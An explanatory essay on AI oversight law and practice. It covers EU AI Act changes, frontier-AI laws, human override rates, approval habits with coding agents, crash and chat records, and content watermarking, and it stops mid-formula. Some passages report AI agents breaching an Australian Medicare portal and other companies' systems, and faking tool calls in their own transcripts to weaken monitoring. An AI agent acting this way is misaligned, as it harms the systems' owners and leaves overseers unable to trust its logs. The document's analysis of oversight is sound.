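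The amendment also dropped the plan for a binding Commission template for monitoring plans under Article 72. That template could have settled how often a provider must examine its data. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. This is sensible for companies that intend to monitor seriously, but it gives inspectors fewer binding requirements to enforce against those that don't.

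Older systems may escape the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer using such a system would have no duty under the Act to assign an overseer or keep logs. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. AI products change often, so many exemptions may not last. But a provider might delay a redesign that would make oversight easier, because the redesign could end the exemption.

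The amendment treats industrial machinery separately. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028, drawing on the Act's requirements for systems and on Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. These provisions include duties to keep logs and analyse performance, but not Article 26's duty to assign overseers and monitor the system. Factories that use AI-controlled machines may therefore have no equivalent duty, although workplace safety law imposes some similar ones.

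A smaller change relaxed the training requirement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Once Article 26 applies, it should still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

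### Frontier-AI laws in California, New York and South Korea

Other recent laws regulate *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. These laws mostly address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules address particular uses, such as hiring. The strictness of the laws is hard to compare, but the same three questions apply to each.

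| Law | Must the developer have a safety procedure? | Must it follow the procedure? | Must it prove that it did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, and publish it | Yes | Partly, in its own reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, and publish it | Yes | Partly, in its own reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | To some extent, by submitting results to a ministry |

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore requires developers to use their safety measures, but lets them choose most of what those measures are. A company that promises to review its models' activity logs every week breaks the law if it skips a week, but a violation would be much harder to catch if the company had promised only "appropriate monitoring". This gives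 companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

Evidence that a Californian developer followed its framework comes largely from the developer itself. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance and protects employees who report serious dangers. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Without audits, the state may learn that a company has ignored its own procedure only through a whistleblower or a serious incident.

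New York's governor and legislature agreed to bring the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations will carry penalties of up to $3 million. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could matter more than the penalties because the office can ask questions before anything goes wrong. Like California, New York does not require an independent audit.

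South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires more proof. Developers of the most computationally intensive systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A separate rule for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending requires human management and supervision, and documents showing what safety measures the business took. Unlike Article 14(4) of the EU Act, this rule makes the supervision itself a duty, although it gives little detail on what supervisors should do.

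The Korean penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and for these safety duties it generally applies only after a business has ignored an order to correct a violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The expected penalty, *qF* in the running-cost rule for pollution controls, is therefore close to zero for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The ministry will receive reports on what developers did, but it has little financial leverage over a developer whose report shows it did too little.

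## Do people who can overrule an AI system do so?

Most AI laws that require human oversight ensure that someone can overrule the system. Whether that person does so depends on having the time, information, skill, authority and incentives, which many organisations fail to provide. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in EU institutions, gives several examples.

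From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to judge whether they suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

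Incentives were the main problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and often issued a debt notice when the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and could in theory reject them. But managers set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without a proper review.

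A reviewer may also worry about blame. Suppose that a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability *p*, and would suffer blame *A* for approving a wrong output and *B* for rejecting a right one. If only blame matters, the reviewer will overrule the system when

pA > (1 − p)B

If *B* is four times *A*, the reviewer has to be more than 80% sure that the system is wrong to overrule it. A ratio that high could easily occur in an office where rejecting an output requires a written explanation and approving it requires one click.

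### Automation bias and its opposite

Even reviewers with enough time and authority may trust a machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors this bias can cause. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, which leads people to reject advice that is better than their own judgment.

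*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

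The suggestions were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often. Correct suggestions may also have raised accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong ones. But wrong advice does seem to do harm by itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

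Doctors may be less easily led in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. The result is also consistent with doctors mostly ignoring the chatbot.

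### An experiment on discrimination

Human oversight is supposed to catch unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To test this, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

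One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The warning was somewhat like the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls for in overseers, but it did not make people warier of the biased generic AI.

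Yet participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, although the generic AI still changed whom people chose. The frequent overriding did not protect applicants from discrimination.

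The experiment paid people for picking good performers and not for being fair, so following the generic AI fit that incentive. This may be realistic, since participants said in later interviews and workshops that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### Overrides by police and judges

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS.

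American judges appear to disagree with their systems more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of the control group. Such error rates are uncertain because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

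A judge can agree with a recommendation without having been influenced by it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Much of the 70% may therefore be cases that the judges would have decided the same way without it. The same could be true of some of the 95% in Spain, because the audit figure does not show what officers would have done on their own.

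Some overrides reflect a difference in values. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores but were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. They may have thought young people were less blameworthy, and a forecast of reoffending does not measure blameworthiness. Judges used the scores less over time, and the public-safety gains the designers expected did not appear.

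Individual skill also matters. A small study of 62 judges, included in the *Man and machine* review, found that some of them did better than the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant information that the algorithm did not have.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

The largest recent figures on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before certain actions, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

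People more often let an AI agent run without any manual approval as they gain experience with it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking each action in advance and instead stepped in when something went wrong.

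Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early rate is low, so reducing the number of requests would probably not be enough.

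An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results when it made the checker the default for many users, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because mistakes in the test environment could not damage anything of their own, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

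*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking code and checking actions seem to be separate habits.

Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which the user probably has an opinion about, while a permission request may show only one technical command. Many rejected plans were presumably safe but not what the user wanted, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger.

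### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are rejecting the right requests. They might be rejecting exactly the unsafe ones, or they might be rejecting requests almost at random.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them, or 50, wrong. Reviewers overrule 2% of the outputs, or 20. Suppose also that overruling a wrong output always corrects it and overruling a right one always makes it wrong.

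| Share of overrides that are right | Errors caught | Good outputs spoiled | Errors in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| A quarter | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| 5% (overriding at random) | 1 | 19 | 68 |

If half of the 20 overrides are right, the final decisions contain 50 errors, the same number as without reviewers. If fewer are right, the reviewers increase the number of errors. Even if all 20 are right, 30 errors remain, because the reviewers overrule too few decisions to catch them all.

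The break-even point of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. If missing an AI's error does ten times as much harm as overruling a correct output, reviewers do more good than harm as long as more than one in 11 of their overrides is right. A hospital could therefore reasonably want its doctors to overrule an AI's "all clear" often, even if most of those overrides are unnecessary.

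To fill in this table for a real system, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, either from what happened later or by planting errors, as Anthropic did. This is much more work than counting overrides, but it comes closer to measuring whether oversight is effective, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as making harm less likely or less severe.

### Ben Green's critique

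Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. They rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't. If he is right, the rules leave the risk in place while helping government agencies justify adopting flawed or controversial systems on the grounds that a person will check them. When a system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

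Green had tested the first part of this argument in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, in which participants made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Evidence also suggests that human oversight makes AI systems look more legitimate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews studies in which people were more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. This evidence is strong, but the evidence that human involvement reduces risk is limited. A patient might trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor had no way to check it.

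In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. She was clearly at fault, but the NTSB also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. A company that asks someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect lapses.

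Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Green's proposal seems right for a system that could deny someone benefits or liberty, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the evidence that people oversee AI badly comes from artificial tasks. A human reviewer can also be useful without catching many errors, such as by explaining a decision or hearing an appeal. An agency could treat the justification as one more document to produce, which would be the kind of paper compliance Green wants to avoid. Public review reduces this risk, but private employers and banks would not normally face such review.

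Empirical proof is also expensive, since results from one hospital may not apply to another. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests that inspectors start with a checklist and ask for an empirical study only if the answers are unclear.

### What the law can ask of overseers

Laux and Ruschemeier also see problems with the AI Act, but they try to make its oversight rules work. The Act expressly requires only the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty. They also think a warning alone is not enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

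A regulator would find it hard to prove that an overseer was biased. One bad decision is weak evidence, since careful people also make mistakes. Experts could examine working conditions, or check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. But people sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose the provider of a hiring system promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves this result may have trusted the system too much, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person is not a sign of unfairness.

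Pushing overseers to be more sceptical could also make them reject more good outputs. This might happen if a provider tried to comply by making its system express doubt about everything. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. The rules could then improve with the evidence, but companies would be less certain about what to do.

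Data-protection law may already give organisations a reason to avoid rubber-stamping. The EU restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered whether the score in practice determined the outcome of a loan application, even though someone at the bank could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making what data-protection law treats as automated decisions.

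The EDPS agrees with Green that human oversight is no excuse for using a bad system and that overseers should not become scapegoats. But it thinks oversight can work under four conditions, taken from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The fourth condition, which is the hardest to inspect, concerns whether the overseer will use the power that the first three provide. Employers can influence those intentions by dropping targets like Robodebt's and by not punishing staff for reasonable overrides.

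### Training and interface design

Training seems to help if it shows people the system's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen an automated system fail during training showed less automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI support when they are also trained in how AI works.

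Explanations of the AI's output have a more mixed record. One study cited by the EDPS found that they can reduce overreliance if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. But in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

A more promising design is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it may suit only a sample of cases or the most serious ones. But it would show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's judgment and whether they were right to, which would help explain figures like the 95% agreement in Spain.

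## Who reads the records that AI systems keep?

When nobody stops an AI system in time, an investigator has to work out what it did and who could have intervened. AI systems usually keep plenty of records that could help. In several recent cases the recording worked, but nobody found the record, acted on it or told the people it concerned.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that investigators would need the recorder to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

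Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, commands to the robot's motors, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that a robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule.

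The draft's requirements fall short of the idea behind it. In each operational record, the only mandatory fields are the time, the size of the record and a checksum, which is a short code for detecting changes. Sensor readings and decisions are optional, presumably because robots differ so much in their equipment. A recorder that stored little more than the time could therefore satisfy the wording. The checksum is also non-cryptographic. It would catch accidental damage, but someone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new checksum to match. The draft was published for comment, and both weaknesses look fixable.

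Deciding how much to keep is harder. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Neither would be long enough if a care home learned that a robot had frightened a resident a week earlier. But the 2022 draft also allows sound clips and camera images, and a week of those from someone's bedroom is a serious intrusion. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left the length of the record and its privacy as questions for research. The draft requires the recorder to store the name of a person responsible for the robot, but it does not require anyone to read the data.

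UN Regulation No. 157, which the EU applies, already requires a recorder in cars with systems that keep the car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it makes an emergency manoeuvre. The log is mainly used to establish whether the person or the system was driving. It would not show why a car failed to react to an obstacle, because that takes sensor data.

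### The crash data Tesla could not find

A Tesla Model S that crashed in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 had recorded much more than that. Its driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

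After a crash, a Tesla normally gathers data from its Autopilot computer into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the system detected and what it told the car to do. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's response when the victims' lawyers began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot under either of the two identifiers it used to search its servers. It concluded that the car had never sent one, and told the court in May 2024 that it had no more log data to produce.

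In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla still did not produce the snapshot, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered all of it from the car. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so the company had held the data for about five and a half years.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial. She found Tesla negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. The plaintiffs also had all the data well before the trial. She therefore ordered Tesla only to pay their legal and expert costs connected with the snapshot and the video.

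Tesla's explanation is believable, since large companies do lose track of files. But a duty to keep records would not have helped here, because Tesla had kept them. The plaintiffs got the evidence because the car held a second copy that Tesla did not control. If someone had scrapped the car, Tesla's mistaken answer would probably have gone uncorrected.

According to the plaintiffs, other logs that Tesla produced late showed that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, that would be nearly four seconds before the impact.

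In August 2025 a jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and awarded $43 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

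Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee was feeling for his phone while pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also say the punitive damages violate Florida law. These arguments are about the car's design and the size of the award, so a ruling on them would not settle how hard a manufacturer must look for its own crash records.

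### Flags without a response

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its software detected the danger to their son as it developed. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%.

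The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says that OpenAI's systems tracked Raine's decline but never stopped it. The original complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, says that the company could have ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

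The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI changed what ChatGPT should do when a user mentioned suicide. Until May 2024, it was supposed to refuse to discuss the subject. Under the new instructions, it was supposed to stay in the conversation and help the user feel heard, without encouraging self-harm. If this is right, the software could have flagged a message as dangerous while ChatGPT kept talking as instructed. Someone in crisis may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, which is a decent reason to continue the conversation but also a reason to bring in a person.

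OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The case is still at an early stage. A judge grouped it with 11 others and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). In August 2026 the coordinating judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

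Human review of flagged messages would take a large staff. According to the plaintiffs' request to group the cases, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in 10,000 of them (an invented figure) sent a message scoring above 90% in a given week, reviewers would have 70,000 accounts to check. At ten minutes each, that is about 11,700 hours of work a week, or roughly 290 full-time staff. OpenAI could afford this, but many of these users would be novelists, students or people worried about a friend, and a stranger would be reading their conversations.

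A company could reduce both the work and the intrusion of reviewing chats by counting each user's flags over time. Twenty-three high scores from the same teenager are much harder to dismiss than one. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls under which trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats and can alert a parent. This review happens only if the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts.

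### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's staff read the flagged conversations of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed eight people, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence. It had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it.

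The company said the conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It added that reporting people too readily threatens privacy and can distress young people and their families when officers arrive unannounced. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the police.

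After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account despite the ban. It told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported the account it banned in June if the new criteria had been in place. It also promised a direct line to the RCMP and better detection of banned users who return.

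A report might not have prevented the attack. The RCMP already knew the attacker and had once taken guns from the home, which were later returned. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, which somewhat supports OpenAI's judgment that the danger was not imminent. But when a company bans someone it considers dangerous without reporting them, it loses sight of that person unless it notices them coming back, and nobody else learns that there was a reason to watch them.

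A lower threshold will also produce more mistaken reports. If police found that 99 of every 100 referrals led nowhere, they might start to take referrals less seriously, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms. OpenAI could help officers judge which cases are urgent by sending the conversation and the reasons for concern, but this would also disclose more about people who have done nothing wrong.

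### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

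Delays like this can happen because a developer takes weeks to notice the incident in its own logs, or because it notices promptly but waits to tell anyone. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident addresses only the second problem, and it gives the developer some reason not to search its logs thoroughly. Even a company that does search can miss cases, as Anthropic did when it searched its test transcripts for intrusions.

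California's and New York's deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents would not necessarily have helped either. Those reports go to the state, and the laws do not require the developer to tell a foreign agency that an AI agent has been inside the agency's systems. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people, but it cannot report a breach it doesn't know about.

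Early notice matters because the victim also has logs, which may be deleted before anyone checks them. An agency that kept its access records for 60 days would have had none left from June by the time it heard in September. It would have to rely on the developer's account of what the agent had seen and copied. A duty to notify the victim directly, with a deadline counted from the incident where possible, would work better here than a report to the developer's home regulator.

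### Why a complete log may not answer the question

Even an investigator who gets the whole log in time may not find the answer in it. If an AI agent at a bank sends a customer's file to an outside address, for example, a regulator may be unable to tell from a complete, unaltered log whether anyone could have stopped it.

| What the log shows | What the investigator needs to know |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05: agent requests approval | Who received the request, and what did it tell them about the file? |
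| 14:02:07: request approved | Did a person approve it, and did that person have authority to refuse? |
| 14:02:08: file sent | Would a refusal have reached the agent in time? |

The log would contain these same three lines whether a manager recognised the file and approved the transfer or the software approved it automatically because an employee had earlier told it to stop asking. Nobody can tell from the log which happened.

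Janssen (2026) generalizes this argument in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. A record can answer a factual question only if some procedure, applied to the record alone, would always give the right answer. Janssen concludes that the record must classify events in the terms the law uses, for example by marking the file as personal data and the address as external. It must also show how the events relate, for example that a particular person's approval covered this transfer and was still valid when the agent relied on it. Proof that nobody has altered the log does not provide any of this information.

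Janssen does not claim that the two are enough, since a well-organised record can still be false or leave things out. The argument also covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events, not questions such as whether a hiring system discriminates, which depend on patterns across many decisions.

One objection is that investigators seldom rely on a log alone. They can interview the manager, check who was on duty and read the software's settings. This is often good enough, but settings change and people forget, especially if the questions come months later. Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One panel would see a plain log, the second would also see how pieces of data were derived from one another, and the third would see the full classified record. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about how events relate, the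 theory would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported results.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds a similar problem in work that people and AI systems share. Typical logs cover the system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. The paper therefore proposes also logging when authority passes between person and system, when a person was due to check the work, how anyone tried to correct a mistake, and who was responsible for the final decision. In the bank example, these records would identify the approver. Keeping them would also mean monitoring employees more closely, and a busy employee could fill in an extra field as thoughtlessly as clicking "approve".

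Developers may not see the point of such records. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, ran a workshop on the EU AI Act at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The developers gave priority to duties that helped users or their own work, and saw duties aimed at verification as box-ticking. This was one small company, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer, so other developers may react differently. Still, the workshop suggests that a log has a better chance of being accurate if engineers also use it to fix faults, since someone who reads a log every week will notice when it stops working. Winfield and colleagues similarly expected designers to use the ethical black box for debugging as well as for investigating accidents.

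### Who checks the developer's monitoring?

Some AI agents have weakened their own monitoring, so a recorder must not depend on the system it records. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If an agent can put false entries in its own transcript, protecting the transcript afterwards only preserves those entries.

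Kainan and Hershman propose storing a coding agent's logs where the agent cannot reach them. A separate program between the agent and its tools can record what passes through, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own software to report it. Signing the log reveals later changes but does not prevent anyone from deleting it. They therefore want the release system to reject any code that arrives without a valid record, which would make a missing log a problem for whoever wants the code released. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software. Their paper does not report results from a working system.

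Moving the logs out of the agent's reach still leaves the developer in control of them. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR could see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

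METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to align the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review is a good argument for letting outsiders read what the public cannot, since someone with only the published report would have rated the monitoring more highly. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR unflattering examples, but a less open developer could show a reviewer only its best evidence. METR's reassurance may not last long. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough harm, the safety of each more capable model will depend more on the monitoring that METR found weak.

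## Do required marks on AI-generated content get checked?

Unlike a log, which stays with whoever runs the AI system, a mark on an AI-generated picture or text travels with it, so people outside the company could in principle check it. For the mark to help someone who sees a fake photograph, the generator has to embed it and the platforms that pass the picture on have to keep it. Someone also has to run a tool that detects the mark, and the result has to reach viewers in a form they understand. Recent laws are strict about embedding the mark and much looser about the other steps.

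### How the marks work

Companies mostly use two kinds of mark. *Signed metadata* is a note stored in the file alongside the content, with a digital signature that makes tampering detectable. The main standard is C2PA, and its notes are called Content Credentials. Suitable software can read them easily, but a screenshot won't include them. An *invisible watermark* is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels, so it is harder to lose.

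Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so a company has to put the mark in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally decides which. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than chance would explain.

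Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind that Google's Gemini has used since 2024. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate words at random, with likelier words coming up more often. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin, and the word with the higher score wins. If the scores tie, the model picks either. The key is as likely to favour one word as the other, so over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would have anyway. But the chosen words have an average score above one half:

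average score = 1/2 + d/4

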